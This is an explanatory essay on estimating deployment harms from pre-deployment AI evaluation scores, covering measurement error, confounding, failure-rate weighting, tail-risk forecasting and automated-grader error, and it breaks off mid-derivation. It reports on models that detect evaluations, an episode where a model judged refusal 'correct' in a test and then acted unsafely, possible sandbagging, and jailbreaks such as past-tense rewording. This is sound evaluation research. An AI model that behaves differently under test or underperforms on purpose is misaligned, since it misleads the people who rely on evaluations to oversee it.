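# Estimating deployment harms from pre-deployment evaluation scores: measurement error and confounding

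## From a test score to a harm: the sequence of events and the questions asked

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before release. A tester gives the model a set of tasks or requests, a grader (a person or another model) labels each output as acceptable or not, and the tester summarizes the labels as an evaluation score, such as the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled. Developers publish these scores in system cards, documents that accompany new models, and rely on them when deciding whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

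Deployment harm is damage to people or property that follows from the released model's use. Estimating it from a pre-deployment test score goes wrong in two main ways. First, the score measures the model's real tendencies with error. Second, people make decisions between the test and the harm, often in response to the score, so a plain comparison of scores with harms mixes up the model's tendencies and the developer's reactions to them, which is a form of confounding. Both problems also arise outside AI. Psychologists have studied error in test scores for more than a century, and epidemiologists face confounding whenever doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

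### The sequence of events

In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests (trials that give some users the new version and the rest the old one) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and no evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers' impressions. He also noted that OpenAI first applied a temporary fix by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation).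 The company then withdrew the update. By then, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

Most releases follow roughly the same order. The model has some latent trait, which nobody observes directly, such as a tendency to flatter or to comply with harmful requests. A test produces a score meant to reflect the trait. Expert testers or a small group of customers then use the model on a limited basis, which produces further findings. The developer adds safeguards around the model, such as an output filter or a changed system prompt, and decides whether to release it. After release, people use the model, some of them in ways no tester thought of. It misbehaves in some conversations, some of the misbehaviour does damage, and someone notices and records some of the damage.

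The last three steps are easily confused. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, treats a failure and a harm as different events. If a customer-service model approves a refund far over the limit, a check on the company's server may still reject the payment, so the failure causes no harm. Harm can also occur without a failure, as when a model does exactly what a fraudster intended. For harm that results from failures, Srivastava multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. A test of the model alone bears on the first of these. Nobody has yet validated his wider method in practice, but the multiplication follows from the definitions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) applies a similar separation to existing tests, sorting 791 evaluation measures by the attribute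 of the system they capture, the hazard that attribute poses, and the harm that might result. For example, a statistic on how often a lending model approves each group of applicants captures an attribute, while the harm is an applicant losing a loan.

Reports are a further step removed. A count of incidents rises when harm rises, and it also rises when journalists start looking.

### The sequence as a causal diagram

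A causal diagram is a drawing in which each variable is a point and an arrow from A to B means that, had A been different, B or its probability would have been different too. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary for epidemiologists, stress that such a drawing represents a theory about how things work, and that two researchers may draw the same question differently. For a model release, a reasonable drawing has these arrows:

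- from the latent trait to the evaluation score, and to the findings from limited use;
- from the score and the findings to the safeguards and to the release decision;
- from the trait, the safeguards and the users' behaviour to misbehaviour;
- from misbehaviour to harm, and from harm to a report of it.

A test score affects harm only through what people do in response to it. If a clerk mistyped the score in the system card, no user's conversation would change until somebody acted on the mistake. Scores and harms can also be correlated because the trait the test is meant to measure influences both.

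A confounder is a common cause of a decision and an outcome, and it makes the two correlate even if the decision has no effect. For example, OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in 2026, that it rated the models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and that it adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile. Greater capability thus leads to both heavier safeguards and more damage when somebody misuses the model. An analyst who compared many such models might find that the most heavily protected ones were involved in the most harm and conclude that safeguards are useless or harmful, even though differences in capability could explain the whole pattern.

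A mediator lies on the path from an earlier variable to the outcome. If a bad score prompts the developer to install an output filter that blocks harmful answers, the filter is a mediator between the score and the harm. Comparing only models that have the same filter would remove the effect that the score had through the filter. OpenAI describes the first half of such a path in its 2026 system card for GPT Live. Red-teamers (people hired to provoke bad behaviour) tested early versions with no protections around the model, and the company used their findings to choose which risks to work on.

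A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases where it takes one value can create an association between those variables that is otherwise absent. The release decision is a collider. Imagine 100 models, half of which score well and half badly. Within each group, half belong to companies with a strong output filter and half to companies with a weak one. Developers release all of them except the 25 that combine a bad score with a weak filter. Among the 75 released models, every badly scoring one has a strong filter, while only half of the well-scoring ones do. Somebody who studied only these models could easily find that bad scores go with less harm. Developers do hold models back in this way. In 2026, Anthropic limited one model to partners doing defensive cybersecurity work because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

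### Score, trait and error

Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, defines a measurement as the recorded trace of a variable, and draws the variable and its trace as separate points in the diagram. The oldest model of how the two relate, from the theory of psychological tests, is a sum:

$$X = T + E$$

Here X is the score, T the trait and E the error. If the error has nothing to do with the trait, the variation in scores across models is the variation in the trait plus the variation in the error. Reliability is the trait's share of the total:

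$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Reliability runs from 0 (the score is all noise) to 1 (no error). Suppose the true rates at which a group of models comply with harmful requests average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A test of 100 requests adds chance error of about 3 points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. Reliability is then 5² / (5² + 3²), or about 0.74. Lengthening the test to 1,000 requests raises it to about 0.97. But if the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the 100-request test is only 2² / (2² + 3²), or about 0.31. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the models being tested. A test that easily separates a model that often complies from one that rarely does may be close to useless for ranking several models that rarely comply.

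Graders also add error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists graded the safety of language models on mental health. Their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of variation in the grades that comes from the answers rather than the graders) between 0.087 and 0.295. The paper attributes this to a poorly specified definition of "safe", which seems right. More training on a vague definition would mostly make the psychiatrists' grades more consistent, not more accurate.

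High agreement does not rule out systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is perfectly reliable. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024) uses sample size to distinguish systematic from random error. Random error shrinks as a study grows, while systematic error would remain in an infinitely large one. The guidance also divides misclassification into two kinds. It is non-differential if people who fell ill and people who did not are equally likely to be placed in the wrong exposure category, and with some exceptions this makes a real effect look smaller than it is. It is differential if the chances of a mistake differ between the two groups. More generally, differential error depends on the outcome or on the conditions that produce it. It can push an estimate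 in either direction, and the standard corrections for error fail when it is present because they assume it is absent.

AI testing has its own source of differential error, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Within each commercial developer's family, the newest model did best. These results are evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, but Li and colleagues note that they did not measure whether models use this ability. If models do use it, the error could go in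 either direction. A model might behave well under test, behave badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences, or underperform on a test of dangerous skills.

There is less evidence about actual behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, compared episodes by whether the model's visible reasoning raised the possibility of a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when it did and 39% when it did not, and two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. The comparison may be confounded, because a blatantly dangerous task both looks like a test and gives the model a reason to refuse. If test awareness did cause the gap, simulation scores would understate how often models act unsafely in deployment. The benchmark's researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. They quote one episode in which the model reasoned that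 refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated evaluation, then poured the liquid anyway. Test design also affects how often models show signs of test awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulated deployments triggered such signs in GPT-5.2 at rates within 2.6 times those of real use, generally much closer than the rates for handcrafted tests.

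### Prediction and causation

Even if the score is a decent measurement, a study could use it to estimate two different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. The first is how much harm will follow, given this score and the way developers currently behave. The second is how much the harm would change if somebody intervened, for example by adding a filter or delaying the release. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write the first as E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among cases with features X. They need potential outcomes to express the second.

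A potential outcome, written Y(a), is the outcome that would occur if a variable were set to the value a. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, and let Y be whether a victim loses money. Y(1) is the result if the chatbot has an output filter, and Y(0) is the result if it has none. Igelström and colleagues list the four possible combinations. The victim may lose money either way, because the fraudster can write the email without the chatbot, or may be safe either way. The victim may also lose money only without the filter, which is the case the developer hopes for, or only with it, perhaps because the refusal sent the fraudster to a better tool. Nobody can tell which combination applies to a given person, because the filter was either on or off and only one outcome happened. Under assumptions, however, researchers can estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many people.

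A score can predict an outcome well and have no detectable effect on it. Since 2012 Wisconsin's education department has run the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses over 40 facts about each public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's output. The system predicted graduation well. Almost 97% of the pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. To see whether the labels helped pupils, the researchers compared those just above and just below the fixed cut-off on a continuous score where the label changes. These pupils are nearly alike in everything except the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is a fair estimate of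 the label's effect. The researchers estimated a 5% gain for pupils on the high-risk side, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%.

That interval includes worthwhile gains, so the study does not prove that the effect was zero. It does show that a forecast's accuracy is weak evidence of its effect. The department's scores would have sorted the students just as well if nobody had seen them, but they would have changed nothing. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast of poor results does not help a student unless somebody follows it with tutoring or money. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that many schools had neither the guidance nor the resources to act. An evaluation score also has an effect only if somebody acts on it, so the meaning of "the effect of a score" depends on who reads it and what they can do.

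The opposite mistake is to treat a forecast as advice. Suppose models with bad scores have caused little harm so far because developers added filters to all of them. Under current practice, it is then correct to predict little harm from a model with a bad score. But if a developer took that prediction as a reason to drop the filters, it would soon become false. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in criminal justice, where a risk score built on records from before a bail reform continues to overestimate risk after it. Such predictions are known in the literature as "zombie predictions".

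Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that many decisions in building language models are causal questions of this sort that developers usually treat as predictive. They represent each decision as an intervention A, the circumstances as X and the result as Y, and ask for the average of Y(a), the result if the developer had chosen a in every case. Their example is a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. Routers tend to send hard queries to the large model, which makes that model look worse than it is.

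In this invented example, a router handles 200 queries, half of them hard. It sends 80 hard and 20 easy queries to the large model, which succeeds on 70% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, or 75 of its 100. It sends 20 hard and 80 easy queries to the small model, which succeeds on 50% and 90%, or 82 of its 100. The small model therefore has the higher success rate in the logs, although the large model is better at both kinds of query. If the router had sent every query to the large model, 82.5% would have succeeded, compared with 70% for the small model. These two percentages are the averages of Y(a), and the analyst can compute them only because the logs record which queries were hard.

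The paper sets out a research programme and reports no new experiment. Most of its outcomes are ones a company can log, such as task success or user preference. Most deployment harm happens where no log exists, so the paper's framing is easier to apply to harm than its methods are.

### Identification: what more data cannot fix

A causal effect is identifiable if the observable data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Identification comes before questions of sample size. Output filters can illustrate each of the usual assumptions simply.

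*Exchangeability* means that, among models alike in everything the analyst has measured, the choice to add a filter was as good as random. A randomised trial achieves this by design. In ordinary records, the assumption fails if a developer added a filter because of private unease about a model. *Positivity* means that every kind of model had some chance of getting a filter and some chance of not getting one. If developers filter all their most capable models, the records contain nothing about how such a model behaves without a filter. *Consistency* means that "a filter" refers to one reasonably definite thing. *Non-interference* means that a filter on one model does not affect outcomes for other models' users. This fails if people whom one chatbot refuses move to another. Igelström and colleagues note that data typically cannot fully test these assumptions. Researchers have to defend them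 using what they know about the process.

Frauen and colleagues argue that measurement error can also prevent identification. If the only grades come from an automated grader that favours long answers, and there are no human labels to compare them with, the effect of a design change on real users cannot be identified from the grades. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

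If a new model's answers average 100 words longer than the old model's and the grader scores them 4 points higher, the answers may really be 4 points better, or they may be no better and the grader may be awarding 4 points per 100 extra words. If single grades have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 graded answers per model put the difference at 4, give or take 2.8, and 40,000 per model put it at 4, give or take 0.28. The larger sample doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, so if the grader is rewarding length, the analyst only becomes more confident in an improvement that doesn't exist. Adjusting for length does not solve this, because longer answers may really be more useful, and a correlation between length and grade fits either explanation.

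Tests can also fail to identify the latent trait, for a similar reason. Frauen and colleagues observe that two different objectives can produce identical outputs during training and then very different behaviour when conditions change. Likewise, a model that reliably declines harmful requests could earn the same safety score as one that declines them only when they are phrased the way testers phrase them, and running more tests with that phrasing would not distinguish the two.

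Even when an effect cannot be identified, an analyst may be able to bound it. For example, one who assumes that the grader adds between 0 and 5 points per 100 words can conclude that the new model's true advantage lies between −1 and 4 points. A larger sample will not narrow this range much, but other kinds of information can. Even a modest set of answers with trustworthy human labels allows a correction for the grader's mistakes.

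## Scaling a test failure rate up to expected harm

Most safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers publish for others to run, mainly report a failure rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 use the share of outputs that pass or fail as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish mild harms from severe ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. Yu and colleagues labelled the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as rough. A 5% failure rate on a typical benchmark doesn't show how often people make that kind of request or what happens after the model complies.

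The simplest remedy is to multiply the failure rate by numbers from outside the test.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose this formula for each category of harmful request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is the category's share of real queries. They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories follow government regulations and company policies, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, the formula gives:

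| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Product | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are four points apart, but the expected failures differ almost tenfold, mostly because WildChat users asked for sexual content far more often. These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Yu and colleagues swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results, which makes violence appear to have more expected failures. The printed result for violence is 0.0115, but the numbers in that row, 0.194 × 0.0079, multiply to about 0.0015.

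The models in this comparison are old, so the numbers illustrate a method but are little evidence of what a current model would do. Ambiguous answers, which get a middle grade on the benchmark, are not included in the refusal rate, so the formula counts them as failures.

Yu and colleagues' claim that the weighting preserves the ranking of models is true within one category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but it can be false for the total. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories and had a higher average refusal rate (85% against 83%), but it refused only 69% of the requests for sexual content, against Llama's 80%. The weighted failures add up to 2.0% of all queries for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, so the model with the better average score has the larger expected exposure.

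In the same paper, Yu and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to newer models, using a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. For scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential-harm burden of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. The gap comes from the assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, a ratio of about 20. Because that ratio is larger than 14, the estimated burden per conversation was lower for the OpenAI model. An estimate like this is a reasonable guide to where a fix would help the most people, but it is a bad way to judge which model is safer to talk to.

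### From failures to dollars

To get from failures to harm, Yu and colleagues work through the example of a company that runs GPT-4 Turbo and faces copyright claims over its answers. They multiply five factors:

- *Queries per year: 3.65 million.* They assume a platform with 1,000 daily users who send 10 queries each. The final figure scales directly with this choice.
- *Share of queries that are relevant attacks: 1%.* In WildChat, 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries matched well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many jailbreaks ask for copyrighted material, so the calculation treats all of them as if they did. It also leaves out people who simply ask for a paywalled article.
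- *Failure rate: 0.6%.* This comes from HarmBench, a benchmark that inserts copyright requests into jailbreak templates collected from real users. The assumption is that these templates succeed about as often as the jailbreaks in the platform's own traffic.
- *Chance that a failure costs money: 0.2%.* This is the number of federal copyright suits in a year (3,944 in 2016) divided by the roughly two million takedown notices that the Lumen database receives annually. It assumes that an infringing answer is as likely to end in court as something a rights holder has already found and complained about. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so the true figure is probably lower.
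- *Loss per claim: $31,591.* This is the centre, on a logarithmic scale, of 202 awards of statutory damages in American copyright cases from 2011 to 2020.

The first four factors multiply to about 0.44 paid claims a year, and multiplying by the fifth gives about $14,000. Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers or half-powers of ten and get $10,000.

The last factor is the wrong kind of average. Expected liability requires the mean award, and $31,591 is what results from averaging the logarithms of the awards and converting back. With awards of $3,000, $30,000 and $300,000, that procedure gives $30,000, while the mean is $111,000. The more spread out the awards, the bigger the difference. If they are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, then

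$$\text{mean} = \text{centre} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. Yu and colleagues place the point two standard deviations above the centre at about $2.9 million, roughly a hundred times the centre, so one standard deviation is a factor of ten and σ is about 2.3. The mean is then about 14 times the centre, or some $450,000 per award, and the yearly liability goes from $10,000 to about $140,000.

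They say they wanted typical severity rather than a worst case driven by rare, catastrophic awards. But an expected value has to include rare awards in proportion to how often they occur, and here those awards make up most of it. Real awards may not follow a lognormal curve at the very top, and an analyst could avoid assuming that they do by averaging the 202 awards directly.

Even with a corrected average, the total would be unreliable. If only one jailbreak in a hundred concerned copyright, the estimate would fall by a factor of 100. The paper presents the calculation as an illustration of the structure, and it serves that purpose by showing which numbers someone would need to find.

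### When the test finds no failures

Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt in AIR 2024, so its calibrated frequency in that category is zero, but it is implausible that the model would never fail in billions of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this problem by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers who take one answer per query miss most of these rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6%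 of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

The largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include rare, high-risk ones. A thousand queries will typically include about one from the riskiest 0.1%, and 100,000 queries about one from the riskiest 0.001%. A developer can measure the largest probability among the thousand queries before release, but wants to know the largest among the 100,000.

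The forecast has three steps. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share of queries S(ψ) scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this: for many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this shape. Finally, they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and find the score that one query in n should exceed, by setting S to 1/n:

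$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative exponent of the elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the one-in-10,000 query, and doing so once more gives about 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query. A test of 1,000 queries with no observed failures would thus predict a query that fails about one time in 60.

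The same line can be used to forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. This risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line on samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the results in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, before safety training. For the single worst query, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. These probabilities span a huge range, however, and 72% of the forecasts fell within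 a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. For aggregate risk, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.5 for the bell curve.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model can express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that would indicate the information was there. The forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were correct 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half. In another experiment, where no one was trying to provoke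 the model, they varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

No deployment in these tests was more than a thousand times larger than the evaluation, so extrapolating from a thousand queries to billions extends the line much further than anybody has checked.

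Researchers have since made the inputs easier to obtain. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more readily, then reweight those answers by how likely the original model was to give them. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate single elicitation probabilities that could be used in the forecast. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates samples on partly written answers that seem likely to turn into the rare event. It describes rare-event analysis for language models as still at an early stage.

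### Do test prompts fail like real ones?

Prevalence weighting and tail extrapolation both assume that test prompts cause failures in the same way as the prompts people will send in deployment. Yu and colleagues multiply a failure rate from one set of prompts by a prevalence from another. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study cases where the distributions differ.

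Test prompts and real prompts in the same category can contain different mixes of requests. Yu and colleagues cite work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct clusters, such as operational planning and fictional role-play. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the planning prompts and 30% of the role-play prompts. A test with equal numbers of each gives a 16% failure rate. If nine in ten real prompts are role-play, the true rate is 27%, and if nine in ten are planning, it is under 5%. Prevalence data for the category as a whole cannot correct this error. A language model generated most of the AIR 2024 prompts, with human review, so there is no particular reason to expect their mix to match real use.

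The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. That is the most extreme result from 25 paraphrases, so it overstates the typical shift, but a large user base will try far more than 25 wordings. Similarly, putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around safety training (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

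Angell and colleagues also found that tail estimates from 30% of their paraphrases predicted well the worst cases among the other 70%. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups. Real users will also make requests that were not in the test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) put the Jones forecast through a harder test on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst size, the real maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so a change in users cannot explain the errors.

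One likely cause is a rare, especially effective type of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this type, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The tail may also curve even without these rare prompts.

These results are less damning than they look, because Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line with only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five scores they computed from WildChat. But more data did not reliably help. For one small model, the forecast of the offensive-word score was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so a developer can't apply a standard correction.

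Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. They warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer. A developer with access to past traffic can narrow the gap between test prompts and real ones more directly by replaying real conversations through the new model, as OpenAI has done. People who build public benchmarks usually lack that option. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found a lack of clarity about how to deal with such threats to real-world validity.

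### Whether the arithmetic suits complex systems

Yu and colleagues also discuss a more basic objection from Roel Dobbe, who writes on system safety. This risk arithmetic comes from engineering, where it works best when parts fail at random and at known rates. Dobbe argues that it may be inappropriate for AI, because AI failures emerge from interactions between models, people and institutions. If so, even a well-calibrated frequency could give false assurance.

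In an invented example, 1% of queries in an ordinary week are attacks and 0.6% of attacks succeed, which makes 60 successes per million queries. In one week out of ten, a working jailbreak spreads on a forum, attacks rise to 5% of queries, and 30% of them succeed, which makes 15,000 successes per million. The true average is about 1,550 per million, but a test from an ordinary week gives an estimate of 60. Multiplying the average share of attacks by the average success rate gives about 500, which is still too low because it treats the two as unrelated when the spreading jailbreak raises both.

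Yu and colleagues reply that the same criticism applies to nuclear power and aviation, whose engineers know that their risk models are incomplete and use them anyway. They use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude, find the biggest contributors to risk, and set conservative lower bounds. They then add safety margins and a qualitative analysis of how the parts interact.

This is a good defence of rough comparisons. Substantial errors in the inputs would not eliminate Claude 3 Haiku's tenfold gap between sexual and violent content. It is a weaker defence of lower bounds, because a product of several factors is a lower bound only if the combined errors make it too small. The copyright calculation counts every jailbreak as a copyright request, which makes it too large by an unknown amount. A real lower bound would require a minimum for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, and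 Yu and colleagues had no reliable figure for that share.

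## Correcting for the mistakes of an automated grader

Every failure rate in these calculations depends on which outputs a grader labels as failures. On large tests the grader is often another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to label hundreds of thousands of answers. An automated grader makes mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Analysts can correct for this, but only if they know the grader's error rates precisely.

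### How consistent automated graders are

A simple way to check a grader is to have it score the same answer many times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two OpenAI models, pairs of answers to 29 tasks and had them score each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both graders, 45% of the variation in scores was noise from one run to the next. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the two answers in a pair differed by 0.19 to 0.36 points on average.

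The graders also picked the better answer in each pair 50 times, and 13.6% of these picks differed from that grader's majority verdict. Removing the deliberate randomness from the graders' output cut this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Wording is the more worrying problem for a safety score because repeating the grading does not average out its effect.

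These two graders are old models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were hard to tell apart, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The graders would probably look more reliable on a mix of good and terrible answers.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading this dependence on the answers can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and returned usable labels for 180 of them. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct labels. KR-20, a common measure of reliability, rises when answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 on the grader's labels and 0.5231 on the correct ones, even though the grader mislabelled 4.7% of the items. In simulations with that error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how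 widely the answers varied in quality.

KR-20 cannot isolate the grader's contribution because one grader with one set of instructions produced all the labels. Comparing those labels with the correct ones was much more useful, and showed that the grader accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

A longer test does not remove every kind of grader error either. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 grades, mostly of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) scored by nine graders. Some graders consistently favour some models. If each model's score is an average over test items and graders, the error variance in a comparison of models is

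$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{item}}}{n_{\text{items}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{grader}}}{n_{\text{graders}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_{\text{items}}\,n_{\text{graders}}}$$

The middle term is the graders' favouritism, and it does not contain the number of items. With one grader, reliability can therefore never exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{grader}}}$$

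On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, this limit was 0.60 across all nine graders, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 across the six current ones. On three other sets of questions, the limits for these six ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. A smaller experiment in which graders picked the better of two answers had a limit of 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a tester would have to run each comparison in both orders. All these grades concerned general quality. The same algebra applies to safety labels, but the limits may be different.

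Adding graders reduces the middle term, but by less than it would if their errors were independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine graders equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 2.9 on a safety dataset, and that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

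### Correcting an observed rate

To correct a failure rate, an analyst needs two numbers about the grader. Sensitivity (se) is the probability that it flags an output that really is harmful, and specificity (sp) is the probability that it passes one that really is harmless. If the true share of harmful outputs is p, the grader flags a share se of the harmful ones and 1 − sp of the harmless ones, so the observed rate q is

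$$q = se \cdot p + (1 - sp)(1 - p) = (se + sp - 1)\,p + (1 - sp)$$

Solving for p gives

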